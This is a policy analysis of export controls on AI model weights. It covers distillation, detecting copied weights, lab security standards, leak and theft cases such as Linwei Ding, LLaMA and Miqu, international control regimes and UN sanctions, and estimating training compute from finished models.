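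Critics will call any of these approaches hypocritical, because US developers trained their own models on other people's writing, often without permission. Some may also train on the outputs of Chinese models. Tom's Hardware cites a South China Morning Post claim that the US company Thinking Machines used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, among other models, to generate early training data for its Inkling model. A law against any training on model outputs would also cover this, so legislators would need to define the offence by the deception or the breach of terms.

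### What distillation does to a control on a weights file

A control on a particular weights file still prevents copying, which is the quickest and most complete form of transfer. It does not stop a competitor from training a student model, because the competitor never receives the file. ECCN 4E091 would have had the same gap, even though it covered a class of models rather than a single file. Suppose the Californian company used $3 \times 10^{26}$ operations to train its model, and a competitor used $6 \times 10^{25}$ to train a student on the model's answers. The teacher's weights would have needed a licence, but the student would have fallen below the threshold unless BIS counted some of the teacher's computing towards it. If the competitor trained the student in China on Chinese chips, the United States might have no jurisdiction over its weights.

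Legislators could instead define the controlled item by what it was derived from, as the Senate's defence bill does when it covers models "substantially derived" from restricted ones. They would then have to decide how much derivation is substantial. If 2 percent of a model's training text came from Claude, that text might have influenced the model a great deal or very little, depending on what it contained. A developer can also train on another company's outputs without meaning to, because much of the public web now contains text that models wrote. To tell these cases apart, a regulator would need to know what went into a model's training, and the model's developer may be the only one with a record.

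## Detecting a digital transfer

A government can punish an unlicensed export only if someone notices it. Several people have a chance to notice a shipment of goods, but the company that holds a file of model weights may be the only one with a chance to notice that someone has copied it.

### What makes a shipment visible

Suppose a dealer sends a hundred servers full of advanced chips to a buyer who isn't allowed to have them. The dealer needs a carrier, which keeps its own record of what it collected and where it delivered it. The dealer also has to file a declaration, and customs officers can open the crates to check it. The crates weigh several tonnes, so a description that doesn't fit the weight looks odd. An auditor who later counts the stock in the warehouse will find a hundred fewer servers than the books show.

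A copied file gives none of these signs. Network operators carry it as a stream of packets and keep no list of the contents. The exporter submits no declaration, and the file has no weight. Most importantly, the original stays in place, so an auditor who counts the Californian company's model files the next morning will find them all.

Copying can still leave traces. The company's storage system and network may log it, and the recipient needs chips to run the model. But the sender controls the logs and the recipient controls the chips, so an outsider can't see either without help. Intelligence agencies that intercept communications might see the traffic, but *Examining intangible controls* (Stewart, 2016) notes that checking companies' compliance with export rules isn't normally their job. They would also struggle to read most of the traffic, since companies routinely encrypt such transfers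 and US export law encourages them to.

### How long a copy takes

A model with one trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, fills 2 terabytes, or $1.6 \times 10^{13}$ bits. The time $t$ needed to send it over a connection that carries $r$ bits per second is

$$t = \frac{1.6 \times 10^{13}}{r}$$

| Outbound rate | Time to send 2 terabytes |
|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second | 27 minutes |
| 1 gigabit per second | 4.4 hours |
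| 100 megabits per second | 44 hours |
| 10 megabits per second | 18.5 days |

At the fastest of these rates, the copy would finish before most security teams could investigate an alarm. The company therefore needs either a slower connection or a system that stops suspicious transfers automatically.

Whether a 2-terabyte copy of a model stands out depends on how much other data the company sends. If the company answers two billion prompts a day, and the average answer has 2,000 characters at about one byte each, it sends 4 terabytes of text a day. The copy would equal half a day's answers, which would be easy to spot if the company sent nothing else. But a company that also delivers video, backs up data and moves models between its own data centres could send many times as much, and the copy would then be hard to notice.

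The difference is much clearer on a single machine. Suppose one running copy of the model produces 10,000 tokens per second across all its users, at about four bytes each. It sends 40 kilobytes per second and would take about 19 months to send 2 terabytes. Even if the company allowed ten times the normal rate, it would have almost two months to notice. The limit has to apply to each copy separately, because a thousand copies together send 2 terabytes of legitimate answers in about 14 hours.

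Limits on data volume work for weights because the files are so large, but they do little against document transfers. If 2,000 pages of chip designs take up 200 megabytes, sending them over the slowest connection in the table would take under three minutes.

### What the holder can see

The Californian company is usually the only one that can detect the weights being copied. It can keep the weights on a few machines, restrict who can read them, require a second person to approve each copy, and log every attempt. For documents, Bromley and Maletta mention software that tags emails containing controlled data so that the company can trace them.

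Stewart suggests that governments could require companies to follow an existing security standard instead of writing a new one. One candidate is the standard for firms that handle payment cards, which requires them to restrict access to people who need it, monitor all access and test their defences regularly. Export authorities could check compliance during their audits. This would enforce basic precautions cheaply, but a standard designed to protect card numbers from criminals is unlikely to be enough to protect a file from a foreign intelligence service.

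Logs are also useful only if someone can tell an illicit transfer from a legitimate one. AI developers have legitimate reasons to copy large files between data centres. Suppose a company makes 2,000 such transfers a day and its alarm wrongly flags 1 percent of them. Staff would have to investigate 20 false alarms a day and might well dismiss a real one. The company can reduce the number of false alarms by allowing large transfers only along a few approved routes.

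An employee whose job includes copying weights is harder to catch, because the log shows an authorised person doing authorised work. The company also can't see what a lawful recipient does with the file. If it discovers a loss, it may prefer not to report it, since doing so could alarm customers and attract investigators.

### How well laboratories protect their weights

In 2024 RAND, a US research organisation, proposed five security levels for model weights, each defined by the attackers it should be able to stop.

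| Level | Attackers the defences should probably stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
| 4 | Routine operations by the most capable states |
| 5 | Those states' highest-priority operations |

RAND researchers identified 38 ways to attack a developer's weights. Their recommendations included keeping all copies on a few closely monitored systems. They thought that stopping the most capable states would take much more investment over several years.

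The public evidence on how well laboratories meet these levels comes mostly from the laboratories themselves. In May 2025 Anthropic said it had introduced more than 100 security controls to protect the weights of its most capable models. They included two-person approval for access and a limit on outbound bandwidth, which makes such large files harder to steal, as described above. Anthropic designed these defences to stop criminal groups and most other non-state attackers, but not sophisticated state attackers. That seems roughly comparable to RAND's third level, though the definitions differ, particularly on insiders.

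A company's list of controls doesn't show how well they work. The best evidence would be the results of attacks by hired testers, but publishing them would show real attackers where to look. A government could ask to see them in confidence. The storage condition in the January 2025 rule might have given BIS a reason to request them for copies stored abroad, if BIS had enforced it.

### What an authority can see

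An export authority usually learns of a transfer after it has happened. It can follow up tips, inspect a company's premises, question its staff and require the company to keep records. According to Bromley and Maletta, once investigators suspect a violation, they can look for evidence in business documents, internal messages and payments. Even a transfer of know-how can leave evidence, because an engineer who travels abroad to teach often brings documents.

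All of this depends on an initial suspicion. When a transfer involves an item that isn't on any control list, governments usually rely on their intelligence services to learn of it in time to demand a licence (Héau and Brockmann, 2024, *Intangible Transfers of Technology and Software*). For listed items, an audit can reveal a transfer that nobody suspected, but only if the company recorded it.

Auditors may also struggle to tell whether a company has falsified its records. Dutch customs officials raised this concern about cloud storage. They could demand a high level of security, but it was unclear how they would check it or recognise false data.

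Cloud providers commonly charge for outbound data, so an inspector could compare a company's transfer log with its provider's bills. If the log shows 5 terabytes leaving in a month and the provider billed for 7, the inspector could ask the company to explain the difference. This check works less well for a company that owns its data centres, and hardly at all for a server in a country that won't admit the inspector.

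### How past violations came to light

Héau and Brockmann collected cases in which missile-related technology and software crossed borders, or may have crossed them, by intangible means, and studied four in detail. None of the four involved AI, but they show how investigators discover such transfers and how long it takes.

| Case | What moved | How it came to light | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3D Systems, a US printing company | Aerospace design files, emailed to a subsidiary in China; violations alleged from 2012 to 2019 | A customer's voluntary disclosure and a federal agent's visit | Settlements in February 2023, with penalties of up to $27 million |
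| Jonathan Soong, US | Flight-test software for a Chinese university on the Entity List; passcodes sent in July 2018 | Not public | Charged in 2022; 20 months in prison |
| Hamid Reza Karimi, Norway | Knowledge useful for hypersonic missiles, shared with Chinese researchers | Not public | Expelled in January 2015 |
| Firefly, a US rocket company | No proven violation, but a foreign investor might have gained access to rocket technology | Investment screening | The investor sold its stake in 2022 |

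In the 3D Systems case, employees emailed design files to the company's Chinese subsidiary to get price quotes as part of routine business, and the company's email system backed the files up to a server in Germany. The company hadn't labelled the files properly or restricted access to them, so it probably didn't notice the problem itself. Once investigators knew where to look, they alleged 151 violations. The settlements came about four years after the last alleged violation and eleven after the first.

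The holder's own safeguard failed in Soong's case. Part of his job was to screen customers for export compliance, but he used an intermediary to sell the software to a university he knew was on the Entity List. Prosecutors charged him about four years after he arranged for the university to get the passcodes, when only about a year remained of the five the government has to bring a case.

The Karimi case shows that investigators can know what happened and still disagree about whether it was a transfer. Karimi, a professor at the University of Agder, had written five articles on hypersonic aircraft with a Chinese doctoral student and other researchers in China. The student listed this research in his application for a Norwegian residence permit, so the authorities had the information before he arrived. A district court overturned the expulsions, accepting that the work was basic research.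 An appeal court disagreed in Karimi's case and held that the collaboration itself, not the published articles, was the transfer.

Screening at Firefly may have been the most useful of the four interventions because it came before any known violation. A similar review could stop a foreign investor from gaining access to an AI laboratory's weights, but it would do nothing about the laboratory's own employees.

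Other cases in the collection brought larger or smaller penalties. Boeing settled for $51 million in 2024 over technical data that foreign employees and contractors in 19 countries had obtained from its document system. The Georgia Institute of Technology posted restricted course materials on infrared weapons technology online, where people in China, Iran and Pakistan downloaded them. The university disclosed the breach, and the authorities took no further action.

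We can't tell from these cases what share of violations investigators detect, because nobody can count the ones they missed. Most of the cases in the collection are also American. Héau and Brockmann attribute this partly to the breadth of US law, which covers deemed exports, and partly to the US government's greater readiness to prosecute violations and publicise them.

A delay of several years would matter more for weights than it did in many earlier cases. Bromley and Maletta describe how the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the first American atomic bomb. Soviet scientists still needed four years to test one of their own. A recipient with suitable chips and competent engineers could run a stolen model within days. The model would probably be obsolete by the time an investigation ended.

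### The theft from Google

The case of Linwei Ding, a Google engineer who stole documents about AI infrastructure, shows how a well-resourced company can miss a theft. According to the US Department of Justice, he copied confidential files to a personal Google Cloud account from 21 May 2022 to 2 May 2023. Prosecutors first counted more than 500 files and later raised the number to more than 1,000.

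The documents covered Google's custom AI chips and the software that lets thousands of chips work together as a supercomputer, according to The Indian Express' *Ex-Google engineer convicted in US for stealing AI secrets for Chinese company* (2026). They would have helped a competitor build a training cluster but wouldn't have given it a finished model.

Google learned in late 2023 that Ding had appeared at an investor conference in Beijing as the chief executive of a Chinese start-up, according to Law360's *Ex-Google Software Engineer Stole AI Secrets, Feds Say*. Security staff then checked camera footage and saw a colleague scanning Ding's badge at his American office on days when he was in China.

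TechTarget's *Former Google engineer charged with stealing AI trade secrets* reports that Ding signed a statement on 8 December saying he had deleted all his copies, and resigned on 26 December. Google locked his laptop a few days later, after it learned about the conference. On 6 January 2024, the day before he was booked to fly to Beijing, the FBI searched his home and found the files in an online account.

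The statement suggests that Google suspected something by 8 December, but that was more than 18 months after the first upload. A limit on outbound volume would probably not have helped, because the files were small. Ding became easier to catch once he tried to make money from what he knew, because he had to present his company to investors, and some of them or their guests could talk to Google.

In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August the judge threw out the espionage counts because prosecutors hadn't proved that Ding knew or intended that he would benefit the Chinese government (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). Each trade-secret count carried up to ten years in prison. On 1 September the judge sentenced him to one day less than a year, though that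 was above the standard range of zero to six months (NDTV Profit, *Who Is Linwei Ding?*). Ding must also pay more than $189,000 in restitution and a $25,000 fine (Business Today, *Ex Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology*).

Ding is appealing his conviction, and the State Department has sanctioned his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. Hess (2026), in *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*, puts the number of sanctioned entities at five.

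Prosecutors charged Ding with theft and espionage, not unlicensed exports, although the Commerce Department helped to investigate. The deemed-export rule would not have stopped him, because he became a permanent resident in 2021, before he began copying files.

### When outsiders recognise a model

Customers, researchers and competitors can sometimes recognise a model after someone publishes it or starts selling access to it. Two early leaks of weights were discovered this way.

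In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its first LLaMA models to researchers who applied for access. About a week later, someone posted them online for anyone to download. The leak was public, so discovering it took no investigation. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but it couldn't retrieve those already downloaded. That July, Meta itself published the weights of the next version, which soon made the leak much less important.

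In January 2024 an anonymous user uploaded a model called Miqu to the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Other users noticed that its answers resembled those of a closed model from the French company Mistral. Within days Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked a compressed version of an older model. The leaked copy contained a watermark, a hidden mark that helps a developer identify its model. Mistral left the file online and suggested that the uploader credit the company.

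Both files apparently leaked through people outside the company who had received them with its permission. That supports the idea behind the 2025 rule's storage condition, since a developer's own security doesn't protect copies held by its customers.

Outsiders found these leaks quickly because the people responsible made the models public. If a foreign intelligence service stole a model and used it only on its own computers, customers and researchers would have nothing to examine. A company that sold access to a stolen model would run a greater risk of detection, but answers similar to the original model's wouldn't prove theft, since distillation could also produce them. Investigators might then need to examine the suspect model's weights.

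### Whether the controls are unenforceable

Critics can argue that only honest people will obey a control on transfers this hard to detect. The usual reply is that companies with valuable assets and staff obey even when detection is unlikely, because they have a lot to lose if caught.

Suppose a company would gain $G$ from an unlicensed transfer and lose $L$ if the authorities found out, with probability $p$. If it cares only about money, it should comply when

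$$pL > G$$

If a transfer would earn a company $5 million and a conviction would cost it $500 million in fines, lost exports and lost access to chips, the company would break even at a 1 percent chance of detection. A small trading firm with only $5 million to lose would break even only if detection were certain. A foreign intelligence service loses almost nothing under US export law, so no realistic chance of detection would deter it.

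The reply is therefore convincing for large AI developers. A transfer by one of them would also normally involve several engineers and managers, any of whom could report it, and the 3D Systems case shows that a customer can raise the alarm too. But the corporate cases above are better evidence that investigators catch disorganised companies than that penalties deter deliberate violations. Most of them look more careless than deliberate, and a transfer that was successfully deterred would not appear among them.

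The reply is weaker for individuals. Ding's sentence and payments may look small to an engineer who hopes to found a valuable company, and Law360 reports that a Chinese venture capital firm had already bought 7 percent of Ding's start-up. Other sentences have been much harsher, and Héau and Brockmann list an American engineer who received 32 years for helping China with cruise missiles. But an engineer who has already moved abroad with the files may never be sentenced.

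Export controls on model weights are at least partly enforceable against established developers and their customers, but largely unenforceable against thieves beyond the reach of US courts. Against those thieves, the developer's security matters far more than the licence requirement.

Governments could still make better use of what developers detect. When a developer discovers an unexplained copy of its model weights, a warning may be useful for only hours or days, for example to a cloud provider that could freeze the account holding the copy. Developers would have less reason to stay silent if the law required them to report such losses promptly and reduced the penalties for those that did.

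## Intangible transfers in international regimes and UN sanctions

Controls in one country achieve little if a buyer can get the same technology from another. Governments have therefore agreed on common lists of what to control, mostly through four export control regimes. These regimes are groups of supplier states, and each member applies the lists through its own laws. The Wassenaar Arrangement, which covers conventional arms and dual-use goods, is the most relevant to AI, although its list has no entry for general-purpose AI models.

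### The Wassenaar Arrangement

The Wassenaar Arrangement has 42 members, including the United States, Russia and most of Europe, but not China. It inherited its approach to technology from COCOM, a committee through which Western states restricted exports to the Soviet bloc. In the 1970s, COCOM members agreed to control technology for everything on their lists "insofar as national legislation allowed". According to Bromley and Maletta, the members narrowed these controls in the early 1990s to technology "required" for a listed item.

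The "required" test, which the American rules also use, is now part of Wassenaar's General Technology Note. The note exempts information in the public domain, the minimum information needed for a patent application, and basic scientific research, meaning work "not primarily directed towards a specific practical aim or objective". A company training a model for sale could hardly rely on the research exemption.

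The General Software Note lists only exemptions, including software in the public domain or generally available to the public. The controls are in separate entries, which mostly cover software "specially designed or modified" for a listed item. A model trained to interpret signals for a listed radar could therefore need a licence, while the weights of a general-purpose model normally don't, even if the model could help an engineer design the same radar.

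Members agreed in 2001 that their laws should permit controls on listed software and technology "irrespective of the way in which the transfer takes place". Under another of their statements, they are expected to control intangible technology only as far as their legislation allows. An email containing listed technology might therefore need a licence in one member state but not in another, even though both share the same list.

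Any member of the Wassenaar Arrangement can block a change to its control list. A 2024 European Commission paper, cited in the National Law Review's *EU export control list update* (2026), mentioned reports of Russia blocking controls on emerging technologies. The Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) lists changes to entries for lasers, cameras and parachutes, among others, but does not mention AI. The next plenary was due in December 2026.

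Even when members agree, they can get the wording wrong. In 2013 they added controls on software and technology for "intrusion software", which police and intelligence agencies use to monitor computers remotely. Security researchers objected that the text also covered network-testing tools and the reporting of software flaws. The United States delayed applying the controls and pressed for changes, and in 2017 members added notes to exempt vulnerability disclosure and responses to cyber incidents. The correction took four years, which would be especially slow for an entry that defined controlled AI models by a fixed amount of training compute.

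### The European Union

EU rules bind member states directly, although national authorities issue the licences. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2021) defines exporting to include sending software or technology out of the EU electronically, making it available electronically to someone outside, or describing it over the telephone. A Dutch company that keeps listed software on a server in Rotterdam exports it by letting a customer in Brazil download it.

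The regulation also covers technical assistance, which includes training, advice and passing on skills, whether in person or remotely. This control is much narrower than the US deemed-export rule. A provider needs authorisation if the assistance relates to a listed item and the authorities have told the provider that the item may be meant for weapons of mass destruction or certain military uses. A provider who knows of such a use must notify the authorities. The rule can apply to assistance given inside the EU to a visitor from outside it, but explaining listed technology to a foreign colleague in Munich doesn't need authorisation merely because of her nationality.

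The EU replaced its control list on 20 November 2026. According to the National Law Review, the additions mainly concern data-centre chips and chipmaking equipment, and it describes none for AI models. Model weights therefore have much the same status as under Wassenaar. A specialised model may fall under an entry for another item, and an authority can require a licence for an unlisted model meant for a prohibited weapons programme.

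Adding an entry for weights would be easier for the EU than for Wassenaar. Since 2025 the EU has listed items that its member states have committed to control even if Russia blocks agreement at Wassenaar. One addition from November covers "libraries", technical databases that enable equipment to counter improvised bombs. This entry defines data by what it enables a machine to do. The EU could try to define a dangerous model in the same way, but a precise definition would be harder to write for a model with thousands of uses.

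### China's catalogue

Mondaq's *AI出海与出口管制* (2026), a Chinese-language guide for manufacturers, describes two overlapping systems that China uses to control technology exports. The first, the Export Control Law, also covers technical data about controlled items, and applies to transfers by Chinese citizens or companies to foreigners. The second is a catalogue of technologies whose export China prohibits or restricts. The version that took effect in July 2025 restricts AI interactive interfaces and personalised recommendation technology. China added both technologies in 2020, after the US government threatened to ban TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold the American business.

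On 16 October 2026 the Chinese government proposed adding 40 technologies to its export controls, 23 of them related to AI. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) reports that the draft would restrict model weights and source code above certain thresholds. Sending the weights to a server abroad would count as an export, though a Chinese provider that owned the server might get an automatic licence. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the controls would still not cover using a model through an API, which lets other programs send it requests.

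Reports differ on which models the draft would cover. The Straits Times describes models trained on "important data" that also have at least two trillion parameters or rank among the world's top ten. Shivam (2026), in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*, treats important data as a separate ground for control and adds a threshold of $10^{26}$ operations, the same figure BIS used in 2025. A three-trillion-parameter model trained only on public text would therefore be restricted under Shivam's description but not under that of The Straits Times. *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), in the state-run Global Times, says the core technology of models trained on sensitive national data would be prohibited outright.

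Of the two main thresholds, only the top-ten ranking could stop covering a model whose weights had not changed, because other models could overtake it. The other threshold, a fixed limit of two trillion parameters, could soon cover many more models, since Alibaba plans models with five to ten trillion.

The draft exempts open-source technology that is already public and promises simpler procedures for other exports involving open-source AI. The exemption would cover weights anyone can already download, but it is less clear whether a company would need approval before releasing new weights.

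The ministries took comments until 15 November, but a registration requirement applied immediately. According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), until the revised catalogue takes effect, companies must register when they sell or license any of the 40 technologies abroad or transfer control of one to a foreign entity, and the commerce ministry can add other cases. Exports of weights that match the draft entries must therefore already be registered, though the older catalogue doesn't list them. In ChinaTalk's view, the government wants the data to help it decide what to license.

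### What can be listed, according to SIPRI

Few control lists name AI models, so an exporter usually has to work out whether an entry for something else applies. In SIPRI's 2026 analysis, Kolja Brockmann suggests looking at how the developer made the model. Training it on data labelled to recognise military vehicles, for example, strengthens the case that it is specially designed for a weapon system.

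This approach works fairly well for arms manufacturers, which often prepare their own training data or commission it. It is much less useful for an off-the-shelf model, because a customer can put the same product into a shop's camera system or a military one. SIPRI concludes that controls can't cover all transfers of such models and data without seriously disrupting commerce and AI development.

It therefore recommends new entries for specific sensitive technologies, such as facial recognition, with technical parameters that would help exporters classify data and models. For other models, states could expand their controls on military end use in high-risk destinations. They could also publish guidance on how they interpret "required" and "specially designed", because states apply these terms differently.

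The proposal is sensible if the concern is a model built for a particular weapon or surveillance system. But it would be least likely to list the most capable general-purpose models, because their danger isn't tied to any particular controlled item. BIS avoided this problem in 2025 by listing weights according to the computation used in training. That makes the entry easier to apply, but it also controls models whose buyers only want to translate documents. SIPRI's end-use controls would instead require an exporter to know what a buyer planned to do with the weights, and the buyer could change those plans later.

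SIPRI also points out that states haven't agreed which military uses of AI are unacceptable. Without that agreement, two governments could classify a targeting model the same way and still disagree about whether to license it.

### What the Security Council requires

UN Security Council resolutions can bind every member state, including those outside the export control regimes. Several of them cover knowledge and training.

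| Resolution | Operative words | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 1540 (2004), all states | "take and enforce effective measures to establish domestic controls" | In force; its committee has a mandate until November 2032 |
| 1718 (2006), North Korea | bars "technical training, advice, services or assistance" related to banned items | In force |
| 2270 (2016), North Korea | bars "specialized teaching or training" useful for its nuclear and missile programmes | In force |
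| 2321 (2016), North Korea | "suspend scientific and technical cooperation", with exceptions | In force |
| 1737 (2006), Iran | bars "any technical assistance or training" related to specified nuclear and missile items | Ended in January 2016; restored in September 2025, but the restoration is in dispute |

Resolution 1540 requires states to control materials, equipment and technology that could help make or use nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. The requirement applies only to items that are covered by a relevant treaty or arrangement or are on a national control list. A model that designs pathogens might qualify if a government listed it, but the resolution itself doesn't control general-purpose model weights.

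The North Korean measures go further because they restrict teaching as well as listed technology. Resolution 2270 mentions advanced computer simulation and related computer sciences, so a university that taught a North Korean student to train large models for physics simulations could well breach the resolution. Resolution 2321 exempts medical exchanges and allows some other cooperation if the sanctions committee approves it or is notified in advance, depending on the field.

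Britain, France and Germany triggered the return of the Iran resolutions under a procedure in the 2015 nuclear agreement. Iran, Russia and China say the restoration has no legal effect. The EU maintains its own Iran sanctions, which *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/759* amended in March 2026. A university's obligations may depend on where it is, because governments disagree about whether the UN ban is in force.

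### How the North Korea panel investigated

From 2009 to 2024, a panel of experts helped the Security Council's North Korea committee monitor the sanctions. The panel could ask governments, companies and universities for information, interview people and visit countries that agreed to receive it. It had no power to search premises or compel anyone to answer.

In its 2016 report, the panel examined a UN-affiliated space training centre in Dehradun, India, which had taught North Korean students since the 1990s. One early student, Paek Chang-ho, had become head of a North Korean satellite control centre and was under UN sanctions. The panel compared the courses with the knowledge needed to design and test a rocket, and concluded that subjects such as launch vehicles and attitude control were directly relevant to ballistic missiles.

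This was good evidence of what the centre had taught, but weaker evidence of how much the teaching had contributed to North Korea's rockets. Paek's career showed why such training mattered, but he had taken his course before the UN first imposed sanctions in 2006, so it did not show that teaching him had been illegal. The panel's stronger complaint was about students the centre had taught after the ban.

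In another case, Ukraine's security service arrested two North Koreans in 2011 who were trying to photograph dissertations on missile technology, including engines and fuel systems. A court sentenced each of them to eight years in prison. The panel used information from Ukraine's investigation to describe the case in its 2013 report, where other governments could learn what North Korea was looking for.

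Russia vetoed the renewal of the mandate of the UN panel monitoring sanctions on North Korea in March 2024, and the panel ceased work at the end of April. The sanctions and the sanctions committee remained in place, but the committee lost its independent investigators. The panel had been examining reports that North Korea was supplying arms to Russia, which gave Russia an interest in ending the panel.

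In October 2024, eleven countries, including the United States, Japan and South Korea, set up the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team to replace the UN panel of experts on North Korea. The team published a report on military cooperation between North Korea and Russia in May 2025 and one on North Korea's cyber activities and overseas IT workers that October. Russia can't veto the team's work, but the team has no UN mandate, and governments that distrust its members can dismiss its findings more easily than the panel's.

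### What an AI agreement could borrow

The panel's methods would suit transfers of know-how between AI researchers better than transfers of weights. Researchers publish papers, attend conferences and list former employers on their websites, so an investigator can establish that two laboratories worked together. Copying a weights file need not involve any public activity. The investigator would probably depend on the developer or a government's intelligence service for evidence, and either might refuse to share it.

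Investigators would also usually start work after the transfer, although their findings could still lead to sanctions or discourage later violations. An agreement that depended on keeping a particular model out of a country would therefore need safeguards at the laboratory and a panel to investigate when those safeguards failed.

The ban on teaching North Koreans would be harder to copy. Few North Koreans study abroad, so most universities can obey it with little disruption. Chinese researchers work in AI laboratories around the world. A similar ban on Chinese nationals would do great damage to research, and China would be very unlikely to sign a treaty that included it.

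Negotiators could at least avoid the weakness that ended the panel by giving the monitoring body a permanent mandate, or a renewal procedure that no single member could block. But the governments with the most advanced AI industries would have to accept this, and they are also the most likely to be investigated.

### The case for using resolution 1540

Stewart's 2016 study for King's College London argues that intangible transfers should not be left to the export control regimes alone. Regime members can agree which technology needs a licence, but preventing transfers of knowledge may also involve visas, university admissions and computer security, over which export officials often have no authority. Stewart suggests using the bodies set up under UN Security Council Resolution 1540 as a forum because the resolution binds all states, covers domestic transfers as well as exports, and addresses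 proliferation to states and terrorists.

When Stewart wrote, Britain required students from outside Europe to get clearance for research degrees in certain subjects, including artificial intelligence. The screening was meant to identify applicants with links to weapons programmes, and the foreign ministry tried to decide within 20 working days. Stewart thinks more states should adopt such screening and tell partner countries when they refuse a visa.

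The forum has another advantage for AI that his study didn't consider. China is outside Wassenaar, but it and the United States both have permanent seats on the Security Council. Both already take part in 1540 discussions, so they could talk about dangerous models without first creating a new institution.

Stewart warns that effective controls on knowledge would be controversial and could conflict with freedom of speech, so he wants governments to concentrate on the riskiest technology. Even this could go too far. He proposes ending the public-domain exemption for some weapons-related documents, and a similar rule for AI could make it illegal to share weights that thousands of people had already downloaded.

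The resolution's subject is also too narrow for most AI policy. It could support controls on a model that helps people make biological weapons, but not on one that is dangerous because it can hack banks. Extending it would require a new resolution, which any permanent member could veto. The 1540 committee mainly reviews what governments report about their own laws. It doesn't investigate violations, so a state could report a law on model weights and never enforce it.

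Later in 2016 the Security Council took a modest step toward Stewart's proposal. Resolution 2325 encouraged states, "as appropriate", to control intangible transfers of technology and access to information useful for weapons of mass destruction. That wording lets each government decide what is appropriate, which is probably why the Council could adopt the resolution unanimously.

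## What finished weights reveal about their training

Suppose two governments agree that nobody may train a model with more than $10^{26}$ operations, the threshold BIS used in 2025. Neither wants foreign inspectors in its data centres, so they agree to inspect only finished models. That would replace activity monitoring with artifact monitoring, and it works only if four premises are true:

1. Every prohibited training run leaves a model behind.
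2. Inspectors can find the model and examine it.
3. They can work out from the model how its developer trained it.
4. They can do this early enough for someone to act on the result.

A developer that wants to break the agreement needs only one of these to be false.

### Runs that leave nothing to inspect

Most training runs leave a model, since that is what the developer is paying for, but the developer can delete it and keep much of the benefit. Suppose the Californian company trains a large model above the limit, distils it into a smaller one and deletes the original. Inspectors would find only the small model, whose training stayed within the limit. A failed run can also be useful, because the engineers learn which settings to avoid, and they have little reason to keep the bad weights.

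The agreement could require developers to keep a checkpoint from every run, but inspectors would notice a missing checkpoint only if they knew the run had taken place. They could learn this from evidence about the training activity, such as the chips, the staff or the electricity bills.

### Models that inspectors never see

If a laboratory never releases a model, outsiders can't recognise it the way they recognised the leaked LLaMA and Miqu models. The model can still be valuable, for example if the laboratory's engineers use it to write code for the next one.

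Inspectors could demand a list of every model a company holds, but they couldn't tell whether the list was complete. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) focuses on computing power instead. To confirm that nobody carried out a prohibited run, a verifier has to rule out both undeclared uses of known computing clusters and the existence of large undeclared clusters. That is a lot of work, but a large cluster is harder to hide than a model because it needs a building and a power supply, while a model fits on a drive.

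### Estimating the operations

Suppose the inspectors do get the file. To find out whether the developer broke the limit, they need to know how many operations the training took. The usual estimate is

$$C \approx 6ND$$

where $C$ is the number of operations, $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of tokens the developer trained on. For each token, the program does one multiplication and one addition for most parameters, or about $2N$ operations in all. Working out how to adjust the weights takes about twice as many again. *Scale or Reason?* (2025) accordingly counts a training step as three forward passes, a forward pass being one run of the model over the text.

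Inspectors can count a model's parameters from its weights file, but the file doesn't include the number of tokens the model was trained on. For example, a model with 400 billion parameters stored at two bytes each takes up about 800 gigabytes.

| Training tokens | Estimated operations | Size of the file |
|---|---|---|
| 15 trillion | $3.6 \times 10^{25}$ | 800 gigabytes |
| 60 trillion | $1.44 \times 10^{26}$ | 800 gigabytes |

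The first model is well within the limit and the second is over it. The limit falls at about 42 trillion tokens, but the number of parameters is the same on either side, because training changes the parameters' values but not their number.

The estimate also doesn't distinguish new text from repeated text. *When Does Reasoning Help Entity Disambiguation?* (2026), which uses it to report the compute used in its own experiments, counts a token each time the developer trains on it, so 60 trillion tokens could be all new text or the same 15 trillion used four times. The formula also leaves out part of the computation that relates the words in a text to one another. That part grows with the square of the text's length, so it can matter for models trained on long documents. *Scale or Reason?* counts it separately.

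Many recent models use a "mixture of experts", in which each token passes through only some of the parameters. For these models, $N$ should be the number of parameters active for each token. DeepSeek reported that its V3 model had 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion were active, and that it trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The active parameters give an estimate of about $3.3 \times 10^{24}$ operations. An inspector who used all 671 billion would get $6 \times 10^{25}$, which is 18 times too high. The number of experts each token uses is normally set in the accompanying code, so an inspector would need that setting as well as the weights.

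### Reinforcement learning and distillation

In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task many times and the developer trains it on the attempts, rewarding the better ones. Generating the attempts and training on them both take computing power. *When Does Reasoning Help Entity Disambiguation?* accounts for generation by adding a term of $2ND_{\text{gen}}$, where $D_{\text{gen}}$ is the number of tokens the model processes while generating. If the model answers each question 16 times, the training pass also processes the question 16 times.

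Suppose the developer of the 400-billion-parameter model first trains it on 15 trillion tokens of text. The model then generates 25 trillion tokens of attempts, and the developer trains it on all of them.

| Stage | Operations |
|---|---|
| Training on text | $3.6 \times 10^{25}$ |
| Generating attempts | $2 \times 10^{25}$ |
| Training on attempts | $6 \times 10^{25}$ |
| Total | $1.16 \times 10^{26}$ |

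The total is above the limit, but without the generating stage it would be below the limit, at $9.6 \times 10^{25}$. BIS's 2025 rule counted fine-tuning but not preparing data, and a developer could argue that generating attempts was preparation. The inspectors would then have to know how many tokens the model had generated, including any the developer threw away.

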